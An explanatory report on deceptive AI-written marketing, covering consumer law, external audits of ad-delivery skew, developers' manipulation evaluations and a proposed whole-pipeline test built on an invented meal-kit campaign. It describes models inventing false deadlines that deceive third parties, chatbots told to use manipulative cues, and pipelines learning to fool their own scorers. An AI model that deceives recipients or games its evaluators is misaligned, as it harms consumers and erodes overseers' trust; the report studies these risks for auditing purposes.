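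A platform could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that others provide. Section 230 probably offers less protection for a line that the platform's own model invented, but the courts have not settled how it applies to generative AI. The developer of the underlying model is further removed from the campaign and would usually have no reason to know that the deadline was false.

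A future FTC could take a stricter view, because the Rytr reversal is not a court ruling. For now, a supplier of general marketing software faces little risk of FTC action unless the supplier knows about a customer's deception or clearly should. In the email version, suppliers see more campaigns than anyone else, but this rule gives them a reason not to examine those campaigns too closely.

### Cancellation rules and the FTC's demands in 2026

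The FTC tried to extend its subscription rules in 2024 with the "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling no harder than signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) reports that it is not in effect. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* says the ruling restored a much narrower 1973 rule. That rule covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment in advance and sends it unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do.

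The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking in March 2026, but only with a request for comments. According to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the FTC included no draft text in the notice and asked whether a new rule is even necessary. If the FTC adopts a rule, its requirements would replace the sections of the Amazon settlement order on disclosure, consent and cancellation.

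New York City has gone ahead with its own rule, which since 1 October 2026 has required companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Such a rule would cover a cancellation page that a model designed, but it would not help someone who subscribed because of a false deadline and only wanted their €60 back.

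CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported requests concern safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Neither report mentions tools that businesses use to write or target advertisements, although the full demands are not public.

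### State laws on advertisements

Some state laws apply to the advertisement itself, so they can protect people who never talk to an AI system. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose conspicuously when an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-made figure that appears to be a human performer but is not recognisable as any specific real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

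If the meal-kit company makes a video in which an invented customer praises its dinners, it has to disclose that the person is synthetic. This duty depends on the advertiser's actual knowledge, so if a platform's tool adds the figure without telling the company, the company probably does not have to disclose it. The platform may not have to either, because it is not selling the meals. The false deadline needs no disclosure under this law because it is only text.

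Another New York law, in force since November 2025, requires sellers that use an algorithm to set prices from a customer's personal data to say so clearly next to the price. If the meal-kit company used each person's order history to calculate an individual discount, it would probably have to tell them. It would not have to disclose using the same data to choose the wording of the email.

California considered a broader approach. Its privacy agency's early draft rules on automated decisions would have given people rights over profiling for behavioural advertising, including a right to opt out. The agency dropped these provisions after businesses objected. The final rules, adopted in September 2025, cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare, and expressly exclude advertising. Businesses that already use automated systems for these decisions have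 until January 2027 to comply.

California's other privacy rules still cover part of the social media campaign. People can tell a business not to share their personal information for ads based on their activity across different companies' services. Businesses that share information for such ads must assess the privacy risks. An adaptive test that the meal-kit company runs on its own mailing list would not normally involve this kind of sharing.

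## Auditing advertising systems from outside

External auditors draw conclusions about a system from its inputs and visible outputs, without access to its code, its data or the company's records. Their audits matter for marketing because people who receive a single message rarely have enough information to notice a problem and complain.

Auditors try to compare outputs from inputs that differ in only one known way, because the cause of a single output is hard to identify. If 60% of the people who saw an advertisement were men, the platform's algorithm could be the reason, but more men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have been paying more to reach women.

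Outside audits have five main designs. An auditor can run a pair of advertisements and compare who sees them, set up test accounts and record what they receive, collect data from volunteers, analyse a public ad repository, or give a writing tool prompts that differ only in how they describe the audience. The table shows what an auditor can learn from each design about four things that matter in the meal-kit campaign.

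| Design | Emails and notifications | Drafts that never ran | Optimisation objective | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired advertisements | No | No | Only the one the auditor chooses | Clicks, but not beliefs or regret |
| Test accounts | Yes, if the account is on the mailing list | No | No | No, because no real customer is involved |
| Donated data and browser panels | Only if volunteers share them | No | No | Only if volunteers also answer questions |
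| Repository analysis | No | No | No | No |
| Matched prompts | Drafts, but not what a business sent | Only the auditor's own | No | No |

### Running advertisements in pairs

In a paired test, the auditor opens an ordinary advertiser account and runs two advertisements at the same time, with the same budget, objective and target audience. Only their content differs. Both advertisements face the same competition for the same people, so a difference in who sees them should come from how the platform treats that content.

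The estimate is the difference between the shares of one group, such as women, in the two audiences:

d = p₁ − p₂, with standard error √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two audiences, and p is the share of women in both audiences combined. Suppose an auditor runs two advertisements for meal kits, one with a picture of a family dinner and the other with a picture of a barbecue. Each gets 10,000 impressions, meaning that it appears on a screen 10,000 times. Women account for 52% of impressions for the dinner and 48% for the barbecue, a difference of 4 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 2/10,000), or about 0.7 points. The difference is more than five times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

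This calculation treats every impression as independent, but platforms often show an advertisement to the same person several times. If 1,000 people each saw the advertisement ten times, the auditor would have 10,000 impressions but only 1,000 independent observations of gender. With two such audiences, the standard error rises to √(0.25 × 2/1,000), or about 2.2 points. The same 4-point difference is then 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. Auditors can largely avoid this problem by counting people instead of impressions, if the platform reports both.

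#### The original Facebook experiments

Ali, Korolova and colleagues developed the method on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. They measured audiences by counting people rather than impressions. A bodybuilding advertisement reached an audience that was over 75% male on average, and a cosmetics advertisement reached one that was over 90% female, although the researchers targeted neither by gender.

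The picture had much more influence than the text. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked. This suggested that Facebook's software was basing delivery on the content of the pictures rather than on people's reactions to them.

To test whether automatic image classification affected who was shown the ads, the team made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures almost completely transparent, so that viewers saw a white square. The ads were targeted at all US adults. Men made up about 58% of the audience for the masculine pictures and 44% for the feminine ones, and the results were much the same whether the pictures were transparent or visible. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so automatic classification is by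 far the best explanation for the difference.

The team also advertised real job listings. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers built their audience from North Carolina voter records, choosing white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer race from Facebook's report of where people saw each advertisement. They excluded the roughly 10% of the audience who were outside the chosen areas.

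The budget also affected who saw an advertisement. When Ali and colleagues ran one advertisement with daily limits from $1 to $50, the share of men in its audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose more of the auctions to show them ads. A paired comparison of two advertisements is therefore valid only if their budgets are the same.

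#### Separating qualifications from skew

A platform could defend skewed delivery of job advertisements by arguing that its software selects for qualifications, and that more men than women have the right experience for some jobs. US employment law allows advertisers to take genuine job requirements into account. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence by pairing jobs with similar requirements at employers with different workforces.

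One pair of advertisements sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and for Instacart, a grocery service where more than half were women. The two jobs require about the same qualifications, so qualifications could not explain why one advertisement reached more women. The 98% figure comes from a British pay report and the advertisements ran in North Carolina, but the test requires only a clear difference between the two workforces. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

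The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, asking both platforms to find people likely to apply. Facebook delivered the two advertisements to significantly different audiences in all nine runs. LinkedIn did so in one of nine, and that difference was barely significant.

They then repeated the Facebook runs with the objective set only to reach as many viewers as possible. The gaps became smaller but were still significant in at least two of the three runs for each pair. Facebook could argue that an employer who asks for likely applicants has requested some of the skew, but that argument is much weaker when the employer asked only for viewers.

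These tests counted impressions, which are not independent if the same person sees an advertisement more than once, and only the platform can check this. The Facebook result for sales jobs would hold even with many repeat views, because every difference was at least 11 standard errors from zero. With ten views per person, every difference would still be at least 11/√10, or about 3.5, standard errors from zero.

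The LinkedIn results are less conclusive. In one run, women made up 54.5% of the identifiable impressions for Instacart and 49.2% for Domino's, a difference of 5.3 points. But LinkedIn withheld the location of more than 40% of impressions, which left about 450 usable ones for each advertisement. The standard error of the difference was 3.3 points, so a test of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. LinkedIn's delivery may have been neutral, or it may have had a moderate skew that the audit missed.

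### Meta's housing settlement

In June 2022 Meta settled *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a lawsuit in which the U.S. Department of Justice accused it of using algorithms that relied partly on legally protected characteristics to decide who saw housing advertisements. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the housing law, and stopped using a tool that found people similar to those an advertiser already knew. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System to make delivery of these advertisements more even by sex and estimated race.

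The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum covers all the groups, such as men and women. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 60% of an advertisement's impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta would have to move 10% of all the impressions from women to men to remove the gap. It shifts impressions by changing the bids it places for the advertiser, so that the advertisement wins more auctions for the under-served group. Meta estimates race from people's surnames and ZIP codes.

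The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* sets targets for the end of 2023. Variance by sex could be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and variance by estimated race could be no more than 10% for 81.0%. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked the results, and the department lists Guidehouse's reports up to December 2024. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Meta's civil rights chief, Austin (2023), said the company had also extended its system for reducing variance to job and credit advertisements in the United States.

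#### An independent test of the system

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, criticised both the targets and how Guidehouse checked them. The targets count impressions, so an algorithm that showed a housing advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as treating the sexes perfectly equally. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and could not verify them against the company's internal data.

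The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many people see it. Using 32,867 political advertisements from Meta's public repository as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that a platform could meet the 81% target and still leave 79% of impressions uncorrected by exempting the advertisements with the most impressions. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the agreement would have allowed it.

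The researchers then ran 36 pairs of advertisements for products such as hair care, golf and insurance. The advertisements in each pair were identical, except that one was declared to be for housing, which turned the system on. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 relevant runs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it.

However, the researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average results of advertisements with the system on. This makes those advertisements look closer to the target than they may have been. The system clearly changed who saw the advertisements, but the audit is weaker evidence that it showed them to the right audience.

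The findings on cost do not depend on that estimate. On average, advertisements with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six runs of the hair-care advertisement, the gap between the two groups narrowed, but both groups saw the advertisement less often. Competition from other advertisers could explain some of these differences, because the two versions ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other.

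Meta's voluntary extension to jobs and credit seemed much weaker. When the researchers labelled the hair-care advertisement as a housing advertisement, 43–44% of impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the system. The comparison used only one product and three audiences, but it gives auditors good reason to test voluntary commitments separately from those that a court supervises.

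Court oversight of the housing system was due to end on 27 June 2026. There appears to be no public information on whether Meta has kept the system running since then. The system would not have covered an ordinary meal-kit advertisement anyway.

### Auditing a live campaign on Google

Researchers usually run paired tests with advertisements they place themselves. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, instead examined a US state agency's real Google Search campaign, which promoted advice and grants for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally.

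It had run two versions for 31 weeks in 2024 with the same settings, except that Google maximised clicks in one and conversions in the other. A conversion was a further click on the agency's website. Men received a consistent majority of impressions in the version that maximised clicks, 55.0% overall. In the version that maximised conversions, they received 48.6% overall, and the direction of the skew changed from week to week. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause, but men in the first version clicked more often than women, which could have led Google to favour them.

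These percentages leave out everyone whose gender Google could not infer. If that is 40% of viewers, and men make up 55% of the rest, the true share of men could be anywhere from 33% to 73%, depending on how many of the unknown viewers are men. The extremes are unlikely, and simulations by Corpus and Koenecke mostly supported their main findings. But people with little online history are more likely to be poor, so a public agency has good reason not to ignore them.

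Splitting a campaign's budget between men and women is one way to reduce skew. Imana and Shen's team had found that this reached more people at lower cost than Meta's system. In the Google campaign that maximised clicks, it reduced the male share of impressions from 55.0% to 52.2%, but it raised costs and excluded viewers of unknown gender. A version that included them reduced the share only to 54.7%, with a 99% interval of 53.3% to 56.1%, so it may not have improved the balance of impressions.

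### Why an advertiser's own A/B test can mislead

The skew that auditors look for also affects advertisers' own experiments. In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns people to two groups and makes a different advertisement available to each. Its ad delivery system then selects who in each group sees the advertisement. As a result, the people who see one advertisement may differ from those who see the other, even though the two groups are alike. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

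In the following invented test, the meal-kit company compares its plain advertisement with the false deadline.

| | Plain advertisement | "Your account closes tonight" |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate among frequent online shoppers | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Click rate among everyone else | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Frequent online shoppers as a share of viewers | 50% | 80% |
| Overall click rate | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The ad with the false deadline does worse among both frequent and infrequent clickers, but it wins the test because the platform showed it mostly to frequent clickers. The company would wrongly conclude that urgent wording works, and might use it in its emails too.

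Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, compared the audiences for different ads in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta, using characteristics such as age, location and the numerical profile that Meta uses for advertising. If the audiences had been alike, about 5% of the comparisons would have been statistically significant by chance, but 25% were. In 22% of comparisons, the difference was larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap.

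They found no such imbalance in 3,204 of Meta's "lift" tests, which compare people who can see a campaign with people who cannot. Meta's system runs the same delivery process for both groups, then withholds the advertisement from the control group at the last moment. A lift test can therefore show whether a campaign caused extra purchases, at least among the kind of people the platform chose to reach.

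Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time, and the paper stresses that divergent delivery is intentional. An advertiser who will keep using Meta's delivery system needs to know how each advertisement performs with the audience it would normally get. This is a fair defence of using the tests to choose an advertisement, but it does not make them good evidence about the effect of the words, which a regulator investigating the false deadline would want to know.

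Advertisers can reduce the problem by using identical settings in both arms of a test and choosing manually where the ads appear. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance under the strictest settings, but only three of the 181,890 tests used those settings, and a search covering two years found just 17 more. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on social media comments, also used a budget large enough to reach nearly everyone in its target audience over several weeks. A budget that large leaves the platform fewer choices about whom to reach, but many small businesses could not afford it.

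The adaptive test in the email version of the campaign does not have this problem, because the company randomly selects who gets each variant and sends it to all of them. The test gives better evidence about the wording than most A/B tests on a platform do, but outsiders cannot see its results.

### Test accounts, volunteers and repositories

Test accounts let an auditor experience a system as a recipient would, and they have been used for longer than paired advertisements. Imana and colleagues describe an experiment in which Google accounts set to female saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs than those set to male. The experiment showed that the gender setting affected which advertisements appeared, but not whether Google's algorithm or advertisers' choices caused the difference. Creating accounts also takes a lot of work, and most platforms prohibit fake ones.

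Test accounts are the only one of the five designs that can directly record a company's emails without help from its customers. Suppose an auditor buys 100 meal-kit subscriptions and lets them lapse. If all 100 addresses are in the first batch, which the company divides equally among its 40 variants, the chance that at least one receives the false deadline is 1 − (39/40)¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. At €60 for a first box, auditing one campaign by one company would cost €6,000. The audit would also miss any targeting based on a long purchase history, which new accounts do not have.

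Volunteers, whose accounts have real histories, can donate copies of their data or install a browser extension that records the advertisements they see. French researchers used this kind of independent record to find that X's advertising repository was missing many advertisements. But browser extensions do not normally record what people see in phone apps, and people willing to install one may differ from other users.

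Small campaigns are also easy to miss. An advertisement that reaches 10,000 people in a country of 50 million adults would, on average, reach one member of a panel of 5,000 volunteers. Even when several volunteers see it, the auditor cannot easily tell why the system chose them, because the auditor did not control the budget or the competing advertisements.

Repositories cover small campaigns better, because they are supposed to include every advertisement on the platform. They help auditors find repeated claims, such as the same deadline appearing week after week, and measure how a platform's advertising is distributed, as Imana and Shen's team did with political advertisements. They are much less useful for explaining delivery. Two advertisements may reach different audiences because the advertisers chose different budgets or objectives, and the auditor usually cannot check those choices.

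### Changing only the audience in a prompt

Matched prompts test the tool that writes the messages, whereas the other designs examine messages after a business has sent or published them. The auditor gives the tool the same request many times, changing only the description of the audience, and compares the results. This can reveal differences in framing that no single message would show. Qiu and Mei argue similarly that slanted framing by AI assistants is harder to detect than a product mention, because detecting it requires a comparison with what the model would otherwise have written.

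In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) used this method on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. The models wrote 1,320 short messages for or against clean energy, covering every combination of two genders, four age groups, five US regions and 11 themes. All three models used more certain language in messages aimed at men than in those aimed at women. A broader score for forceful language, which also counted commands and active verbs, was significantly higher in messages aimed at men for GPT-4o and Llama but not for Mistral.

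The word-counting behind these scores is crude. Islam's list of uncertain words includes "can", so "we can power progress" counts as hesitant, although most readers would find it confident. The messages were about climate policy, and nobody tested them on readers. The study is good evidence that the models write differently for men and women, but not that either group would find the messages written for it more persuasive.

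Other audits have looked at commercial material. *Towards Equitable AI* (2025) had ChatGPT write 1,700 finance slogans for 17 audiences, including one described only as "any individual". Comparing each group's slogans with those for "any individual" helps show which groups the model treats as exceptions. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) used software to estimate the gender and race of people pictured in real advertisements and in images that three AI models generated from the same messages. That software makes mistakes, which could account for some of the apparent bias in the pictures.

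Language models may also influence which advertisements people see. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two models that judge how well an advertisement matches a search. Changing the advertiser's identity or the language of the text could change the judgment, and some results for job searches followed gender stereotypes. The researchers work for Microsoft and took many of their examples from real advertising logs, which outsiders do not have. An outside auditor could still repeat the tests that used invented searches if the model was publicly available.

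None of these studies counted false claims, but an auditor could easily use the same method to count them. Suppose an auditor asks a tool for 200 emails to lapsed subscribers aged 18 to 24 and 200 to those over 65, and finds invented deadlines in 4 of the first group and 12 of the second. The rates are 2% and 6%, a difference of 4 percentage points, which is just over two standard errors. Independence is less of a concern here than with impressions, because the auditor can generate each email in a separate session.

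The result would apply only to the tool and prompts that the auditor used. A meal-kit company might add its own instructions, and a platform's built-in tool might use a model that the public cannot otherwise access. An auditor can open an advertiser account to test such a tool, but might not see the changes the tool makes once an advertisement is running.

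## Testing models and whole pipelines from inside

Model developers, software vendors and the businesses that buy from them can examine much of what outside auditors cannot, including unused drafts and optimisation objectives. The leading developers already test their models for manipulation, mostly in conversations. These tests do not cover the later steps, in which a business ranks, selects and sends what the model wrote.

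### How developers test for manipulation

Google has published the most detail about its tests. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold, which Google calls exploratory, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, and so cause harm on a severe scale. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says the threshold concerns "direct human-AI interactions". The meal-kit email would be far below this threshold, because recipients never interact with the model and lose at most €60.

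Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of the model with 610 people in the UK. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google measured changes in people's opinions and their willingness to sign a petition or donate money. The chatbot had more influence than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than the previous model, and it did not reach the threshold.

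*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of the same model with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants exchanged at least five messages with a chatbot about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. A comparison group turned over cards that favoured one side. The researchers then asked people to act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment.

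Two chatbots had the same hidden goal. One was explicitly told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and the other was told not to deceive anyone. In the policy studies, the first used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%, yet they were about equally effective at changing beliefs. Counting manipulative cues is therefore a poor way to measure how a message affects people.

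The cards are the closest thing in these studies to a marketing email, and in the health studies they strengthened people's existing preferences more often than the second chatbot did. But Google uses the cards as its non-AI comparison, so the studies don't measure how persuasive a one-way message from the model would be. Researchers could measure this by adding a group that reads cards written by the model, and another that reads only the cards that did best in an earlier test. Google has released the study materials, so outsiders could run these tests too.

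OpenAI used to run a test that was closer to marketing. For the o3-mini system card, published in January 2025, people read an online forum post inviting others to change the poster's mind, then rated single replies, written by people or by models, for persuasiveness. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main safety framework, saying it would deal with the problem through usage rules and guidelines for its models.

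Other tests measure whether a model is willing to persuade at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on clearly harmful topics. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested had tried in about a quarter of such cases. Gemini, however, had become worse. Counting attempts is useful for topics such as terrorism, but a model that writes marketing emails is supposed to persuade, so the count would not show whether its emails are honest.

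| Test | Form | Who is persuaded | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro | Conversation, compared with cards | 610 people in the UK | Opinions, petitions and donations |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Conversation, compared with cards | 10,101 people in three countries | Beliefs, commitments, money and manipulative cues |
| OpenAI's forum test | One written reply | People reading someone else's discussion | Ratings of persuasiveness |
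| *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* | Conversation | A simulated person | Whether the model tries to persuade |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a section on harmful manipulation, next to those on weapons and cyberattacks. None of the tests in the table includes purchases of a real product, refunds or complaints.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

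Developers of the most advanced models can follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Every company following the code's safety chapter must assess harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The others are weapons capable of mass harm, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

The Code is voluntary. According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), it had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. If Meta has a model covered by the Act's systemic-risk rules, it must show compliance another way.

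The Code's definition of harmful manipulation can include one-way messages. It covers distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". It mentions conversations as a particular concern, but also people who "cannot reasonably detect such influence". That description fits recipients of the meal-kit email fairly well.

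The Code also requires developers to test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including similar surrounding software. They must consider any ways they know customers already use similar models. A developer that knows businesses connect its model to a ranker and a live test should therefore test a similar setup before release. This is the best basis in current EU rules for requiring developers to test more than conversations.

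However, a developer could argue that false deadlines are not a systemic risk, because the AI Act limits that term to risks specific to the most advanced models. El and Zou found that models with only about 8 billion parameters wrote misleading sales pitches, so a model evidently does not need to be advanced to invent a deadline. The argument is weaker for a system that writes a different message for each of millions of people and learns from their reactions, because a more advanced model might do this much better.

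Companies that follow the Code must monitor how their models behave and what effects they have after release, including in the companies' own products. Google has signed the Code and uses its Gemini models in its advertising tools, so its monitoring should cover any of those tools that use a systemic-risk model.

The Code's suggested monitoring methods include user feedback, incident reports, conversations with affected groups and privacy-preserving log analysis. Logs are more promising than feedback for finding a false deadline, since recipients don't know which company's model wrote it and so are unlikely to reveal it through feedback. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the EU's AI Office and the signatories met on 17 July to discuss how information about real-world use could support this monitoring.

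### Why testing the model is not enough

In Meta's email experiment, a typical AI-refined email did no better than the average human-written one. Most of the gain came from using a ranker and recipients' responses to select the winning email. Someone who tested a typical draft would have concluded that the model wrote no better than an ordinary copywriter. A developer testing the writing model before release would have had neither the ranker nor the responses.

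The ranker is too small to attract the AI Act's special duties. Lee and colleagues built it on a version of Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion parameters. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates training calculations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. With 10 trillion tokens, a model of this size would need:

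6 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²²

This is 0.6% of the threshold. Lowering the threshold to include such models would be a mistake because it would also cover a vast number of harmless ones. The Code's chairs say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. The ranker also doesn't write text, so it can't be tested in a conversation.

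The best reply is that a more capable writing model raises the risk of every pipeline built on it. Lee and colleagues say of their own system that live testing cannot find a winning message that the model never wrote. If a model writes more convincing false claims, a pipeline that runs thousands of adaptive tests has more persuasive messages to select from.

Making a model safer can reduce false claims across all the businesses that use it. Suppose 10,000 businesses each ask for 40 drafts, and 2% of the drafts contain a false claim, for a total of 8,000. If the developer reduces the rate to 0.5%, the total falls to 2,000 without the businesses having to do anything. Achieving the same reduction by inspecting individual campaigns would take more work.

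Developers should keep testing their models and add tests of one-way commercial writing. These tests can estimate how many false drafts a business will receive. But the business's pipeline could still select those drafts over accurate ones, so only a test of the whole pipeline can show how many false messages the business sends.

### What developers can see and forbid

Developers set rules for their business customers as well as for people who use chatbots. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies prohibit fraud, scams and spam but allow ordinary marketing. OpenAI's October 2025 policy also prohibits political campaigning, so a political party could not use OpenAI's models for the slogan generator that the European Commission left off the high-risk list. A developer can suspend a customer that breaks its rules. The Code of Practice's examples of further safeguards include filtering inputs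 and outputs and limiting access to approved customers.

Enforcing a rule against deceptive marketing is difficult because the requests look normal. A request for an email that will get more opens, like the requests in Meta's system, could just as well come from an honest campaign. A filter for sentences such as "Your account closes tonight" would also catch emails from companies that really are closing inactive accounts. The developer would have to ask the customer, or look for patterns that are hard to explain innocently, such as a company announcing its final day every week for a year.

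Developers also have limited access to business traffic. They commonly keep requests briefly to check for abuse, and some customers can arrange for the developer not to store them. Even with complete logs, developers could not tell which of the 40 emails performed best.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that creating marketing material made up 4.7% of the business traffic it examined. This modest share measures requests to the model, not how many people read the results. One request can produce an email for 100,000 people, whereas a request to fix code may affect only the programmer. It would be more informative to know how much of the marketing text goes into automated tests and how often it contains claims that weren't in the customer's request.

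Written guidelines for models can protect people who are not users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows from everyone else and says Claude should not deceive third parties on a customer's behalf. It also says that Claude is not lying when it writes persuasively at a user's request. Under these principles, Claude may write an enthusiastic email for a meal-kit company but may not help the company trick its subscribers.

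The model still has no way to verify whether the account is closing. If the employee mentions a deadline, there is little reason to doubt it. If nobody has mentioned one, the model can leave deadlines out or reply by asking whether there is one. Asking works in a chat but not in an automated pipeline that requires exactly five finished texts, as Meta's prompts do. Leaving out unsupported claims is therefore the safer default.

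A developer could test this with existing methods by giving the model 1,000 plain marketing emails, asking for versions that would get more clicks, and counting how many of the new versions contain a deadline, discount or other claim missing from the original. The test needs no human participants and is much closer to how businesses use these models than a five-turn conversation about public policy.

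### Models that anyone can download

Developers lose most of these controls with open-weight models, which others can download and run. The developer cannot monitor or filter the email vendor's requests, or suspend the vendor's access. Google's framework warns that releasing a model's weights may also let people remove its built-in safeguards.

The licence can still contain rules. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models, for example, prohibits using them for fraud or to distribute spam. But Meta would normally learn of a breach only from someone else, such as a customer of the vendor, a regulator or a journalist.

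Developers of open-weight models can still test them before release, publish the results and provide tools that check text for unsupported claims. After release, oversight depends on the companies running the pipeline, so testing the whole pipeline becomes more important. It is no harder than with other models, because the vendor still has the prompts and drafts and the meal-kit company still knows whether it is closing accounts.

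### Testing the pipeline step by step

The following test combines methods that researchers and companies already use separately. A business could run it with its software vendor, and an auditor could check the results if both companies gave the auditor access to their records.

1. Log every variant, including those that never ran, together with the prompt, the model version, the ranker's scores, the optimisation objective and the number of people who received each one. Meta's system keeps the best of ten drafts from each run, so it discards about 360 drafts to obtain 40.
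2. Score every variant for false claims and for pressure. Someone who knows the business compares each factual claim with the company's records. The scorers should not know which variants got the most clicks.
3. Compare the scores before and after optimisation. The first figure gives every draft equal weight, and the second weights each variant by the number of people who received it.
4. Keep a randomly chosen group that receives no optimised messages. One part of it gets the plain email and another part gets nothing.
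5. Count cancellations, refunds and complaints in every group for long enough to include the second subscription charge.

For the pressure score, a company could start with the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted, which include guilt, fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. Others, such as making people doubt their own perception, will be rare in a meal-kit campaign. A real deadline should not count as false urgency, so this score also depends on the company's records, which show whether a deadline is real.

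A language model could do much of the scoring, but the company would first have to check it against human judgment. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 human annotations of 499 chatbot messages to check theirs. They had validated it only on conversations about public policy, so they did not use it for the finance and health studies. A company should be equally cautious about using that model on emails.

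If the company also uses the score to reject drafts before launch, it needs a second scorer for the evaluation. Otherwise the pipeline may learn to write text that the first scorer wrongly accepts, much as extra rounds of rewriting fitted text to the quirks of Meta's first ranker.

The fourth step costs the business some sales if the optimised messages work, but it is still practical. The delivery-app trial that Jeunen and colleagues described kept a tenth of its audience on the usual messages for 11 months. People should stay in the same group across campaigns, since the effect of repeated deadlines may take months to appear.

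### The test applied to the meal-kit campaign

The figures in this example are invented. The meal-kit company randomly divides its 100,000 lapsed subscribers into three groups. It sends nothing to 20,000 people and the plain email to another 20,000. The remaining 60,000 go into the adaptive test with 40 variants. The company is testing its pipeline for the first time, so it scores the variants only after the campaign.

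The scorers find false claims in two variants, including "Your account closes tonight". Five others make no false claims but pressure the reader, for instance by suggesting that the company's cooks feel abandoned. In the adaptive test, the software divides the first 20,000 emails equally, so each variant goes to 500 people. It then sends more of the remaining 40,000 to the variants with the most clicks.

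| | Variants | Share of variants | Emails sent | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 2 | 5% | 21,000 | 35% |
| Pressure without a false claim | 5 | 12.5% | 10,500 | 17.5% |
| Neither | 33 | 82.5% | 28,500 | 47.5% |

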